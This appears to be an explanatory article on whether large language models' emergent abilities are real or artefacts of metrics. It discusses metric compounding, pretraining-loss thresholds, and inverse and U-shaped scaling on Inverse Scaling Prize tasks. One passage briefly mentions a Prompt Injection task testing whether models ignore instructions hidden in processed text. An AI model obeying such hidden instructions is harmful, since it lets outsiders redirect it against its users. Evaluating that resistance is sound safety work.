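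Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that chance produced some of the jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and ten model families, so anyone looking for sudden jumps has about 88,000 combinations to search (Schaeffer and colleagues say about a million, but their own figures don't multiply to that). Noise could well explain isolated cases, but it is less likely to explain all 67 tasks that Wei and colleagues listed as jumping.

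### Producing jumps on purpose

If the metric can create a jump, it should be able to create one where nobody has seen any. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of sudden new abilities in vision models, so they tried to produce jumps there by changing only the scoring.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, trained on a standard collection of photographs. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new score, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this score stayed near zero and then rose sharply, much like a published curve of language models' scores on a BIG-Bench task about identifying chemical elements.

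Compounding had the same effect on transformers trained to classify handwritten characters. They improved steadily when each character was scored separately, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they had to classify every character in a short sequence correctly to earn any credit. A third kind of network, trained on handwritten digits, gave the same result. In the 2021 discussion, nostalgebraist had wondered whether forcing a model to do a task in several steps could induce discontinuous scaling in any task. These experiments suggest that it often can.

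These results show that a metric alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. The GPT-3 and LaMDA results are better evidence for that, because the outputs stayed the same and only the metric changed.

### When only the whole answer is useful

Many people replied that exact match is the right measure. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and giving 37 partial credit for being closer than −2.591 doesn't help test whether the model can add. Wei thinks benchmark scores should reflect what people want from a model, because researchers work to raise those scores.

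The *Emergent abilities and grokking* post argues that reasoning usually requires a series of steps that must all succeed, so abrupt improvement is a real feature of many tasks. A commenter in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, applies this to dangerous abilities. A system that can complete 90% of a pathogen's design might be harmless, while one that can complete all of it might not be.

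Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that complete answers can matter. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies on whether people's own judgements have thresholds of this kind. Their claim is about what a jump in the score shows about the model, which Wei's example does not address. Under the simple formula, a model gets half of all five-token answers right when p reaches 0.87, but needs a p of 0.993 to do as well on 100-token answers. The same steady improvement would therefore seem to bring a new ability at one model size for short answers and at a larger size for long ones. Both thresholds are real for the user, but they come from the task, and the model need not have entered a new phase at either.

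### Choosing a metric afterwards

Smooth improvement under another metric is less reassuring if nobody could have used that metric to predict the jump. Wei says he has seen no substantial evidence that smooth substitutes can predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. In his work with colleagues, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, makes a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. The paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so she considers the abilities still unpredictable.

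In the LessWrong thread, one commenter complains that researchers chose accuracy before they knew anything about scaling, whereas critics picked edit distance to explain the jumps away. Anyone can turn a rising curve into a straight line by rescaling its vertical axis after seeing the data. Another commenter replies that partial credit is a natural idea and that teachers avoid it mainly because it takes more work to mark. As a test, this commenter predicts that progress on most benchmarks will continue to look smooth under edit distance and the Brier score.

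The charge of hindsight is unfair when applied to the metrics, because the Brier score dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting and counting edits is an ordinary way to compare two strings. But it is reasonable to ask for predictions, since all three tests by Schaeffer and colleagues examine the effect of changing a metric, and none forecasts a large model's score from the scores of smaller models. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer nevertheless said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The paper's evidence doesn't support so broad a claim.

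In principle, a researcher who knows n and can extrapolate p can forecast the expected exact-match score as pⁿ, however sharply it rises. One participant in the thread explains why this matters by comparing two warnings about computer hacking. The first is that models will suddenly become competent hackers at 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, and the second is that they will do so at some level nobody can predict. Both changes would be sudden, but only the first warning gives people time to prepare. Schaeffer and other colleagues later found that forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests also requires the probabilities of the wrong options.

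### What counts as partly right

A researcher who accepts partial credit still has to decide how to award it. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model answering 2724 when the correct answer is 9724. Edit distance penalizes only the one wrong digit and ignores that the answer is off by 7,000. An answer of 9698 is off by only 26, but three of its four digits are wrong. It scores worse than 2724 on edit distance and better on numerical error, so the researcher must first decide what counts as progress in addition. Wei calls any such choice arbitrary. Havlík sees the dispute over metrics as being about both a score's mathematical form and what the score means for mastery of the task.

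In the Quanta article, Koyejo describes the measure as how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. But a model can improve on this measure without learning to add. If it has learned only that the answer has four digits and fills them in at random, it will get one digit in ten right on average and make 3.6 errors per answer. That is a better score than a model would get by writing words or a number of the wrong length. Errors could therefore fall smoothly, first because the model's formatting improves and later because its arithmetic does, and the curve would not show when the cause changed.

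The loss on the correct answer uses only the probability of that answer, so it does not require ranking wrong answers. It can still improve because the model has learned the format. Objections to partial credit therefore weaken the case that GPT-3's addition improved steadily throughout, but they do not restore the case for a sudden change, because exact match cannot distinguish better formatting from better arithmetic either.

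### Jumps that survive partial credit

If all-or-nothing scoring caused the jumps, partial credit should remove them. Wei and colleagues found that it did not on three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers. Performance still rose sharply under every metric that the benchmark provided for those tasks, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which can all reward an answer that does not match the reference exactly.

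Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some partial-credit metrics also respond sharply. BLEU computes the share of an answer's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. If each word is right independently with probability p, the shares are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p^2.5. BLEU therefore compounds errors too, though less severely than exact match does on a five-token answer. The score is also zero if any share is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word answer that is identical to its reference but scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence.

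Their simulations show a similar problem with ROUGE-L-Sum, which scores an answer by the words it shares, in the same order, with one or more references. The score falls sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%.

This reply also weakens Steinhardt's translation example, in which GPT-3's BLEU score rose from about 5 to 25 points out of 100. By the rough formula above, the underlying probability per word would have risen from about 0.30 to 0.57, so BLEU shows a near doubling as a fivefold gain. But a near doubling is still fast for a fourfold increase in size, so the metric explains only part of the jump.

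Two pieces of evidence are harder to explain by the choice of metric. BLEURT is a trained model that rates how well an answer conveys the meaning of the reference, and the analysis of BLEU and ROUGE does not extend to it. Wei also points to transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. Compounding success rates across tokens cannot explain that kink, because the loss of an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

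Later work has found other abrupt patterns under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports a tipping point that remains under the Brier score. Zhao and colleagues' training runs still fall into separate groups when scored by the highest loss on any one token of the answer. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, said in the Quanta article that some jumps remain even when the model makes a one-step prediction or the metric is continuous.

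### The assumption of a smooth loss

The derivation depends on loss falling smoothly on the particular task. Slides from a reading group at Stanford (2026) make this point and add that many of the abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of the probability per token. The regularity of pretraining loss doesn't show that loss falls smoothly on a particular task, because pretraining loss is an average over many tasks.

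Some later accounts treat the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues assumed as a finding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents their paper as showing that the loss and the probability per token follow a smooth power law beneath the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the power law for illustration and say that their argument does not require it. On language models, they measured edit distance for four sizes of GPT-3 and the Brier score for a few LaMDA tasks.

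A jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy does not by itself show a new phase, because steady improvement can produce the same curve. A real break in p would also make pⁿ jump, so the curve is not evidence against a phase either. Telling the two apart would require the probabilities for that task from models at closely spaced sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that some abilities reported in the literature appear to be mirages, but they explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also discuss two accounts on which sudden change could be real. Caballero and colleagues describe scaling with several power laws joined at breaks, so the trend in performance can change at a particular size. Michaud and colleagues propose that models learn discrete subtasks, which they call quanta, and that larger models can hold more of them. A task that needs several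 quanta would become possible only when a model had learned them all, so the compounding would happen inside the model rather than in the metric.

The argument also applies only to scores that stay flat and then rise. Wei cites tests where performance falls over several model sizes before it rises, and doubts that any change of metric would smooth those curves. Compounding cannot explain the fall, because pⁿ rises whenever p does.

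## The case that the threshold lies in pretraining loss and not in size

A model's size is a poor guide to how much it has learned, because two models of the same size may train on very different amounts of text. Meta's LLaMA-13B, released in 2023, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of its parameters and less training compute. Its developers had used more text and filtered it better. Training compute is also a poor guide, since the same amount can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, and the resulting losses differ. For these reasons, Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, and on some tasks they still found a threshold.

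### One curve for three sizes

Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same basic design. They trained the two smaller models on three trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. The researchers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on twelve tasks. They then plotted each checkpoint's task scores against its training loss.

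On each of the twelve tasks, the three models' results fell on a single curve when plotted against pretraining loss. If size mattered apart from its effect on the loss, each model should have had its own curve. When the researchers plotted the results against training compute instead, they no longer fell on a single curve for most tasks.

Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, on a schedule planned for the whole run. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may thus be worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models, each to the end of its own schedule, with 300 million to six billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens. The results for these models also fell largely on common curves.

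Two other model families gave similar results. Du and colleagues read the points for four sizes of LLaMA off published plots, and most lay on one curve. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which did worse than smaller models at the same loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the plots caused this, but they could not check. The points for Pythia, a family with public checkpoints, also fell on one curve for each of six tasks.

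### The tasks that stayed at chance

The twelve tasks come in six English and Chinese pairs, and they split into two groups.

| Kind of task | English | Chinese | Score as the loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Rose from the first checkpoints |
| Choosing a likely continuation | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Rose from the first checkpoints |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Rose from the first checkpoints |
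| Finding what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Rose from the first checkpoints |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until about 2.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At chance until about 2.2 |

On the last four tests, models of all three sizes did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Du and colleagues were surprised that tests in different languages and formats shared a threshold. The match is a little less surprising because GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K and C-Eval is an exam collection much like MMLU. They also found loss thresholds on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

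There is much less evidence for the threshold than for the common curve. All 28 extra models stayed close to chance on the four hard tests. The largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and the LLaMA plots did not include those tests. The value of 2.2 therefore rests on three training runs.

A toy experiment gives the idea some independent support. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of several sizes learned to recall material from earlier in their input. The larger ones needed fewer training examples to acquire the ability, but nearly all the models acquired it at about the same pretraining loss. In one setting, the smallest model acquired it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

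Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to difficulty. RACE and MMLU both consist of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, but RACE supplies an article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know it. The multiple-choice format alone is therefore less likely to have held models back on MMLU. But difficulty does not explain why exam questions and word problems become possible at the same loss.

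### Defining emergence by loss

Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. On a scale where guessing scores zero, they write the score at loss L as

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. They then substitute the scaling law for models that train on a fixed amount of text, L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss that the largest models would approach. The ability then appears at a size of

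N* = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

The sizes at which Wei and colleagues saw jumps would be values of N*. These sizes are not fixed, because more training text lowers L∞, which lets a smaller model reach η. Suppose, with invented numbers, that η is 2.2, α is 0.3, and a model with one billion parameters has a loss 0.4 above L∞.

| Training text | L∞ | Size needed to reach a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 2.0 | 10 billion |
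| More | 1.9 | 2.6 billion |
| Most | 1.8 | 1 billion |

A researcher who used only the smallest amount of text would conclude that the ability needs ten billion parameters, while one who used the largest amount would find it at one billion. If L∞ were 2.2 or higher, no model would acquire the ability, however large. A threshold in loss therefore explains how thresholds in size have moved since 2022.

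The definition is too broad, though. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 65,000 tokens in the vocabulary Du and colleagues used would have a loss of about 11 and could do none of the twelve tasks. Every ability is therefore absent at some high loss and present at a lower one, including the eight that improved smoothly. The other four were still at chance when the loss was already low and other scores had been rising for some time, so it would be more exact to say that they have a late threshold.

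### Testing the metric objection

MMLU and C-Eval are multiple-choice tests scored by accuracy, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies to both. Du and colleagues rescored their checkpoints on these tests with two continuous measures. Let ŷᵢⱼ be the probability that the model gives to option j of question i, and let yᵢⱼ be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. For M questions, with c(i) as the correct option of question i,

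CorrectChoiceProb = (1/M) Σᵢ ŷᵢ,c(i)

BrierScore = (1/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)².

The first is the average probability of the correct option. The second adds up the squared errors on all the options, so with two options it is twice the version used for the beagle example.

Both measures showed the same tipping point as accuracy. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues point out that it can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. The early improvement therefore may not be the steady progress that Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. In MMLU and C-Eval, each of the four positions holds the correct answer equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets a perfect 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 halves that score to 0.75,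 also without using the question. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and the models did not get below 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

The average probability of the correct option is a more convincing measure because it doesn't have this weakness. A model that gives the same four probabilities to every question averages 0.25, whatever those probabilities are. Even a slight preference for correct answers would raise the average. If the correct option were just 10% more probable than each of the others on every question, the average would be 0.268. A curve that stays at 0.25 therefore means that the models had almost no tendency to favour the correct option, and that the flat curve was not caused by a cutoff in the scoring.

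Du and colleagues also re-examine the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. They infer that those scores had been divided by the number of options, because one value would otherwise be implausibly low. If they are right, random guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. The smooth curves would then show smaller models approaching the score for guessing, with no sign of ability before the last point. Xia and colleagues had found smooth gains in the probability of correct options, to which Du and colleagues similarly reply that wrong options can gain probability at the same time.

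This is the best answer so far to the claim that metrics create the jumps, but it covers only two of the four tests. Du and colleagues scored the other two, GSM8K and its translation, by exact match on the final answer after the model had written out its reasoning, so compounding errors could still explain why those scores stay near zero and then rise.

### A bend is not a break

The formula for the new definition does not require a jump, although it looks like a switch. If f is close to zero just below η, the score rises gradually from chance and the curve only bends. Du and colleagues also describe their results this way.

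It's hard to tell from a plot whether there is even a definite point where the curve bends. Researchers often fit task accuracy with a logistic function of the loss, an S-shaped curve that Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, write as

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

Here b is the score for guessing, a is the most a model can gain above it, L₀ is the loss at which it has made half that gain, and k, which is negative here, sets the steepness. This curve has no threshold. With b at 25%, a at 50 points, L₀ at 2.0 and k at −20, accuracy is 25.1% at a loss of 2.3, 25.9% at 2.2, 31.0% at 2.1 and 50.0% at 2.0. Most people looking at a plot of it would say the ability appears at a loss of about 2.2.

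The smaller tests may also have hidden some early progress. Du and colleagues used 14,042 MMLU questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points near chance, so a gain of one point would be barely detectable. C-Eval had only 1,346 questions and a standard error of about 1.2 points. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, a model that could solve one problem in a thousand would have a 27% chance of scoring zero.

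Easier versions of a test can reveal differences between models below the threshold. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested Delphi, an open series of models that differ in training compute, on GSM8K. Models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP scored close to zero. When the prompt included a worked solution with half of its words hidden, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. This shows that models that all score close to zero can differ in how close they are to solving the problems, but it does not prove that the small models had some of the original ability, because using a partial solution is a different skill from solving a problem from scratch.

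### Losses that cannot be compared

A loss threshold of 2.2 would be most useful if researchers could look for it in other models, but Du and colleagues warn that losses aren't directly comparable between models with different training texts or tokenisers.

The tokeniser matters because the loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 550 nats. If one model's tokeniser splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their average losses are 2.2 and 2.75 nats per token. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. In bits, the usual unit, both models score about 0.79 per byte.

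The mixture of text matters too. A model might have a loss of 2.4 on ordinary web pages and 1.0 on computer code, which is easier to predict. Its average loss would be 2.26 on a corpus with 10% code and 1.98 on one with 30%. Those averages are on different sides of the threshold, even though the model's abilities are the same.

Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on one public set of documents, with a correction for vocabulary size. This helps, but the threshold still does not carry over to models trained on different text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,000 checkpoints to compare loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to common tests. It measured general loss on the same documents for every model, in bits per byte so that models with different tokenisers could be compared. Models trained on different text still followed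 clearly different curves. Even removing duplicate documents from a corpus shifted the curve slightly.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' other results favour Du and colleagues. When the training text stayed the same, model size, context length and optimiser settings made little or no difference to the curve. Changing the tokeniser or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different design, made only a minor difference. The common curve therefore seems to hold well beyond Du and colleagues' own models, as long as the training text is the same. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues mostly tested common sense, science and general knowledge, and they included no mathematical word problems.

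### Equal loss, unequal scores

The clearest exceptions have appeared on word problems. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same data with different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters. Their new method, also called Nexus, makes a copy of the model and adjusts it by a small step for each batch of text in turn, then uses the copy's total movement to update the model itself. This favours parameter values at which training on different kinds of text would change the model in similar ways.

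At three billion parameters, the ordinary model reached a loss of 1.606 and scored 44% on GSM8K, while the Nexus model reached 1.602 and scored 59%. The difference in loss cannot account for the difference in scores. Between the ordinary models of one and three billion parameters, the loss fell by 0.22 and the GSM8K score rose by 26 points. At that rate, a 0.004 drop in loss would add about half a point. The Nexus model also solved more than 95% of the problems that the ordinary one had solved, which makes it less likely that the two got lucky on different questions.

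The gains were uneven. The Nexus model scored eight points higher on a harder mathematics test, but only one point higher on MMLU and three points lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. At one billion parameters, the gain on GSM8K was only two points. Some of this variation may be chance, since Zhao and colleagues found that training runs with different seeds formed one cluster in pretraining loss but several in MMLU results.

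Models with the same pretraining loss can also differ in reasoning ability if their designs differ. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied models in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Adding experts while keeping the number in use fixed always lowered the pretraining loss. Results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved with it, as Du and colleagues would expect. On GSM8K, however, the loss on the correct answer fell at first and then rose while the pretraining loss kept falling, which contradicts the rule that performance always improves as pretraining loss falls. Among models with equal pretraining loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better.

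Other experiments also found differences in performance that pretraining loss does not explain. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), models that ran the same layers several times did better on reasoning tasks than ordinary models with equal pretraining loss, while scores on memory tests closely followed the loss. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on the tests. All three results fit the idea that multi-step problems require a certain amount of sequential or per-token computation, which the average loss does not capture.

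Du and colleagues had said they did not consider fundamentally different architectures or training methods, so these cases show the limits of their claim more than they refute it. But some exceptions involve ordinary choices such as weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes models that differed only in this setting. Some had similar pretraining losses but different results on later tasks, and in some cases the model with the lower loss did worse.

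Such exceptions are possible because pretraining loss is an average. If mathematics makes up 1% of the tokens, a model's loss on mathematics could fall by 0.3 without changing the average if its loss on everything else rose by about 0.003. Hu and colleagues found that a program predicted task scores more accurately from the model's probabilities for individual tokens than from their average alone. The common curve probably holds for models with similar designs and the same training text because their losses on different kinds of text fall together. If so, a threshold in the average may reflect a threshold in a smaller part of it, such as the loss on mathematical text, and a change in training that affected that part more than the rest would shift the average loss at which the threshold appears.

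## The case that models pass through a stage of wrong reading

On some tests, scores fall as models grow instead of staying flat and then rising. Researchers call this inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues attribute several of these falls to a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one but leads to a wrong answer. The smallest models can do neither task, so they guess. Larger ones can do the easier task and confidently give its answer. If still larger models can do the real task, scores rise again, and the full pattern is called U-shaped scaling.

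Suppose that on a two-option test a model does the real task on a share t of the questions, does the distractor task on a share d, and guesses on the rest. If the distractor always leads to the wrong option, then

accuracy = t + (1 − t − d)/2 = 1/2 + (t − d)/2.

A small model that can do neither task scores 50%. A medium one that does the distractor task on 60% of the questions and never does the real task scores 20%. A large one that does the real task on 90% and the distractor task on 10% scores 90%. This fall and recovery in accuracy is the detour from the beagle example. Accuracy depends only on the difference between t and d, so a model that does each task half the time also scores 50%.

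The smallest models might instead already do the distractor task, and larger ones might do it less often. Scores would then start below chance and climb steadily, with no guessing stage and no fall. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers need to know how the smallest models score.

### A contest for tasks that get worse

McKenzie and colleagues collected examples through a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, with a prize pool of $250,000. Each entry had to include at least 300 questions, a case for why the task mattered, and plots of GPT-3's scores. The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the results did not just reflect quirks of GPT-3. Because a test with a wrong answer key would also show inverse scaling, they had crowd workers answer a sample of questions from each winning task. The workers agreed with the key at least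 98% of the time. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a larger prize.

The organisers attribute four of the 11 results to distractor tasks, which are easier than the intended task and give the wrong answer. They attribute another four to memorised text that overrides the instructions, one to human errors that models imitate, and two to solved examples that are correct but misleading. These categories overlap. For example, a model that recites a famous quotation instead of changing its ending is repeating memorised text, but it is also doing an easier task that gives the wrong answer.

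NeQA, the set of negated questions, is one of the four distractor tasks. Small models scored about 50% on its 300 questions, but beyond roughly 10²² training FLOP, the Gopher, GPT-3 and Anthropic models did worse than chance. In Sig Figs, another of the four, models have to round a number to a given number of significant figures. For example, the options for rounding 93786.33378597 to two significant figures are 94000 and 93786.33. A model that rounded to two decimal places instead would choose the second. All the model families started at chance on this task, and most fell well below it as the models grew. To score consistently below chance, a model has to be fairly good at rounding to decimal places.

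### Which curves turned upwards

None of the contest's models was trained with more than about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest model was trained with over four times as much compute. With PaLM 540B included, six tasks were U-shaped, four still showed inverse scaling, and one improved at every size. The table shows results for the ten tasks scored by accuracy, with the distractor that the researchers propose for each. The first six are U-shaped.

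| Task | Distractor task | True task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | Ignore the "not" | Answer the negated question | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its outcome | Judge it by its expected value | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 |
| Sig Figs | Round by decimal places | Round by significant figures | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 |
| Memo Trap | Recite a famous quotation | Give it a different ending | 55 | 34 | 31 | 40 |
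| Modus Tollens | Give the likeliest answer, human errors included | Reason validly | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 |
| Resisting Correction | Continue with the likeliest text | Copy the text exactly | 93 | 73 | 77 | 83 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Continue a pattern | Break it as instructed | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Into the Unknown | Pick what resembles the prompt | Pick what helps solve the problem | 50 | 50 | 36 | 37 |
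| Redefine | Use a symbol's usual meaning | Use its new meaning | 72 | 65 | 57 | 44 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Copy the last example's answer | Do the arithmetic | 22 | 40 | 45 | 91 |

The models clearly go through all three stages only on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. On the other four U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model did worse than the smallest. It scored 40% on NeQA, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had only begun to recover from the misreading.

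The smallest model scored too high on two of the U-shaped tasks to have been guessing. In Resisting Correction, the model must copy a sentence exactly, including its mistake. The smallest model scored 93%, perhaps because it had learned less about which words to expect and so was less likely to correct the mistake. It scored 100% on Modus Tollens, but the right answer in that task is always "Yes", so a model that always answers "Yes" gets full marks without doing any logic.

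Repetitive Algebra is the best example of the simpler pattern. The smallest PaLM model scored 22%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and scores rose with each increase in model size. The smallest model seems to have already been misreading the task, and the larger ones did so less. However, the smallest model in a family may already be past the guessing stage, in which case a steady rise could be the second half of a U-shaped curve.

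U-shaped scaling is also hard to distinguish from inverse scaling with only four models. The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, tests whether a model ignores an instruction hidden in the text it is processing. Wei, Kim and colleagues scored it by loss and class it as inverse, although the loss improved from 2.2 to 1.7 between the two largest models. GPT-4 later did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had barely begun to improve again, but scored below chance on Memo Trap.

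Wei, Kim and colleagues call their list of distractor tasks speculative and did not test it. They note that measuring performance on a distractor task alone would be an imperfect test, because skill at this easier task may help performance on the real one as well as hurt it.

The stage a model appears to be in depends on the prompt. With one solved example before each question, PaLM 62B scored 33% on NeQA and PaLM 540B scored 62%. With written reasoning added to that example, the scores were 69% and 89%. PaLM 62B therefore seems to misread negated questions under the first prompt but understand most of them under the second.

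### Measuring the distractor separately

Negation allows a better test than most tasks, because the distractor is the same question without the "not". In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) expanded NeQA to 1,718 two-option questions and used 100 of them to compare models. They measured each model's accuracy on the original questions and on the negated ones, and how well it could tell the two kinds apart.

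If a model ignores the "not", it gets a negated question right exactly when it would have got the original wrong. Its score on the negated questions should then be 100% minus its score on the original ones. The table applies this rule to the four GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Original questions | Prediction if it ignores "not" | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 44% | 56% | 54% |
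| Babbage | 47% | 53% | 54% |
| Curie | 61% | 39% | 36% |
| Davinci | 76% | 24% | 33% |

The predictions are close for the first three models but less accurate for Davinci. That error may be partly chance, since the sampling error on 100 questions is about five points, or Davinci may have processed a few of the negations correctly. Either way, the models' growing ability to answer ordinary questions accounts for most of the fall.

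Cohere's models provide even clearer evidence of misreading. When the prompt included a few solved negated questions, the two smaller models scored 51% and 52%, and the two larger ones scored 8%. Guessing on a balanced two-option test would score about 50%, so the larger models must have been able to answer the original questions and given those answers almost every time.

The recovery is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further. One version of Davinci answered 88% of the original questions correctly but could not tell them from negated ones, and it scored 31% on the negated set. Of two later versions, one told the two kinds of question apart 95% of the time and scored 56% on the negated set, while the other did so 99% of the time and scored 71%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that question answering improves roughly in a straight line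 with scale, that understanding of negation follows an S-shaped curve with a sudden transition, and that the two trends combine to produce a U-shaped curve.

This is broadly right, but it predicts a much higher score than the second version of Davinci achieved. If a model takes in the negation on a share u of the questions and would answer a share q of the originals correctly, it should score uq + (1 − u)(1 − q) on the negated set. That model had a q of 0.94. It told the questions apart 95% of the time, which implies a u of about 0.90 if it guessed on the rest. It should therefore have scored 85%, but it scored 56%. A model can evidently recognise that a question contains a negation without using the negation in its answer. The later versions also differed from the earlier one in their training, so this recovery isn't purely an effect of scale.

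The 100 questions also make the fall look more typical than it is. To make the trends easy to see, Zhang and colleagues drew them from a set on which scores for the original questions clearly rose with model size. In two other parts of their collection, GPT-3's scores neither rose strongly on the original questions nor fell strongly on the negated versions.

In their most persuasive experiment, they changed the suspected cause directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on review sentences, each followed by a statement that it did, or did not, suggest something was good or bad, and varied how often "not" appeared. After one pass through the data, scores on negated sentences fell with model size when 0.01% of the statements contained a negation, fell and then rose when 0.1% did, and rose throughout when 1% did. After three passes, scores fell and then rose at 0.01%, and rose steadily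 at 0.1%. Scores on sentences without "not" rose with size in every case.

Training minimises the average loss, so rare sentences have little influence until the model has learned the common ones. This explains why a model might go through a stage of ignoring negation, and why more data or more training would shorten it. The stage depends on the training text as well as the model's size.

### Easy and hard questions in one average

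If a test mixes questions that models misread with others that they don't, its average could hide the misreading. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose that this is why scores on some tests stay flat and then jump. They ran 56 models from 19 families on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks, and scored each answer by

score = −(p − 1)²,

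where p is the normalised answer probability of the correct option. A perfect answer scores 0, the worst possible answer −1, and an even split between four options −0.56.

For each test, Wu and Lo marked by eye the training compute at which accuracy began to rise sharply. This was about 3 × 10²² FLOP for MMLU, 6 × 10²² for arithmetic and 2 × 10²³ for questions in Persian. They averaged each question's score over all the models trained with less compute than this, ranked the questions by their averages and divided them into equal groups.

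Scores on the hardest questions first fell with scale and then rose. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, and the second rise started at about the compute where accuracy began to increase sharply. Below that compute, the average stayed flat because the opposite movements roughly cancelled, then climbed quickly once both groups improved together.

Examples from Pythia show the two patterns. Asked what people make from cacao seeds, the models with 70 million, 160 million and one billion parameters gave "chocolate" probabilities of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32. In a hard question, one person plays tic-tac-toe and another goes down an empty slide, and the model must judge whether either did anything clearly wrong. The probability of the correct answer, that neither did, fell from 0.48 to 0.06 and then rose to 0.29.

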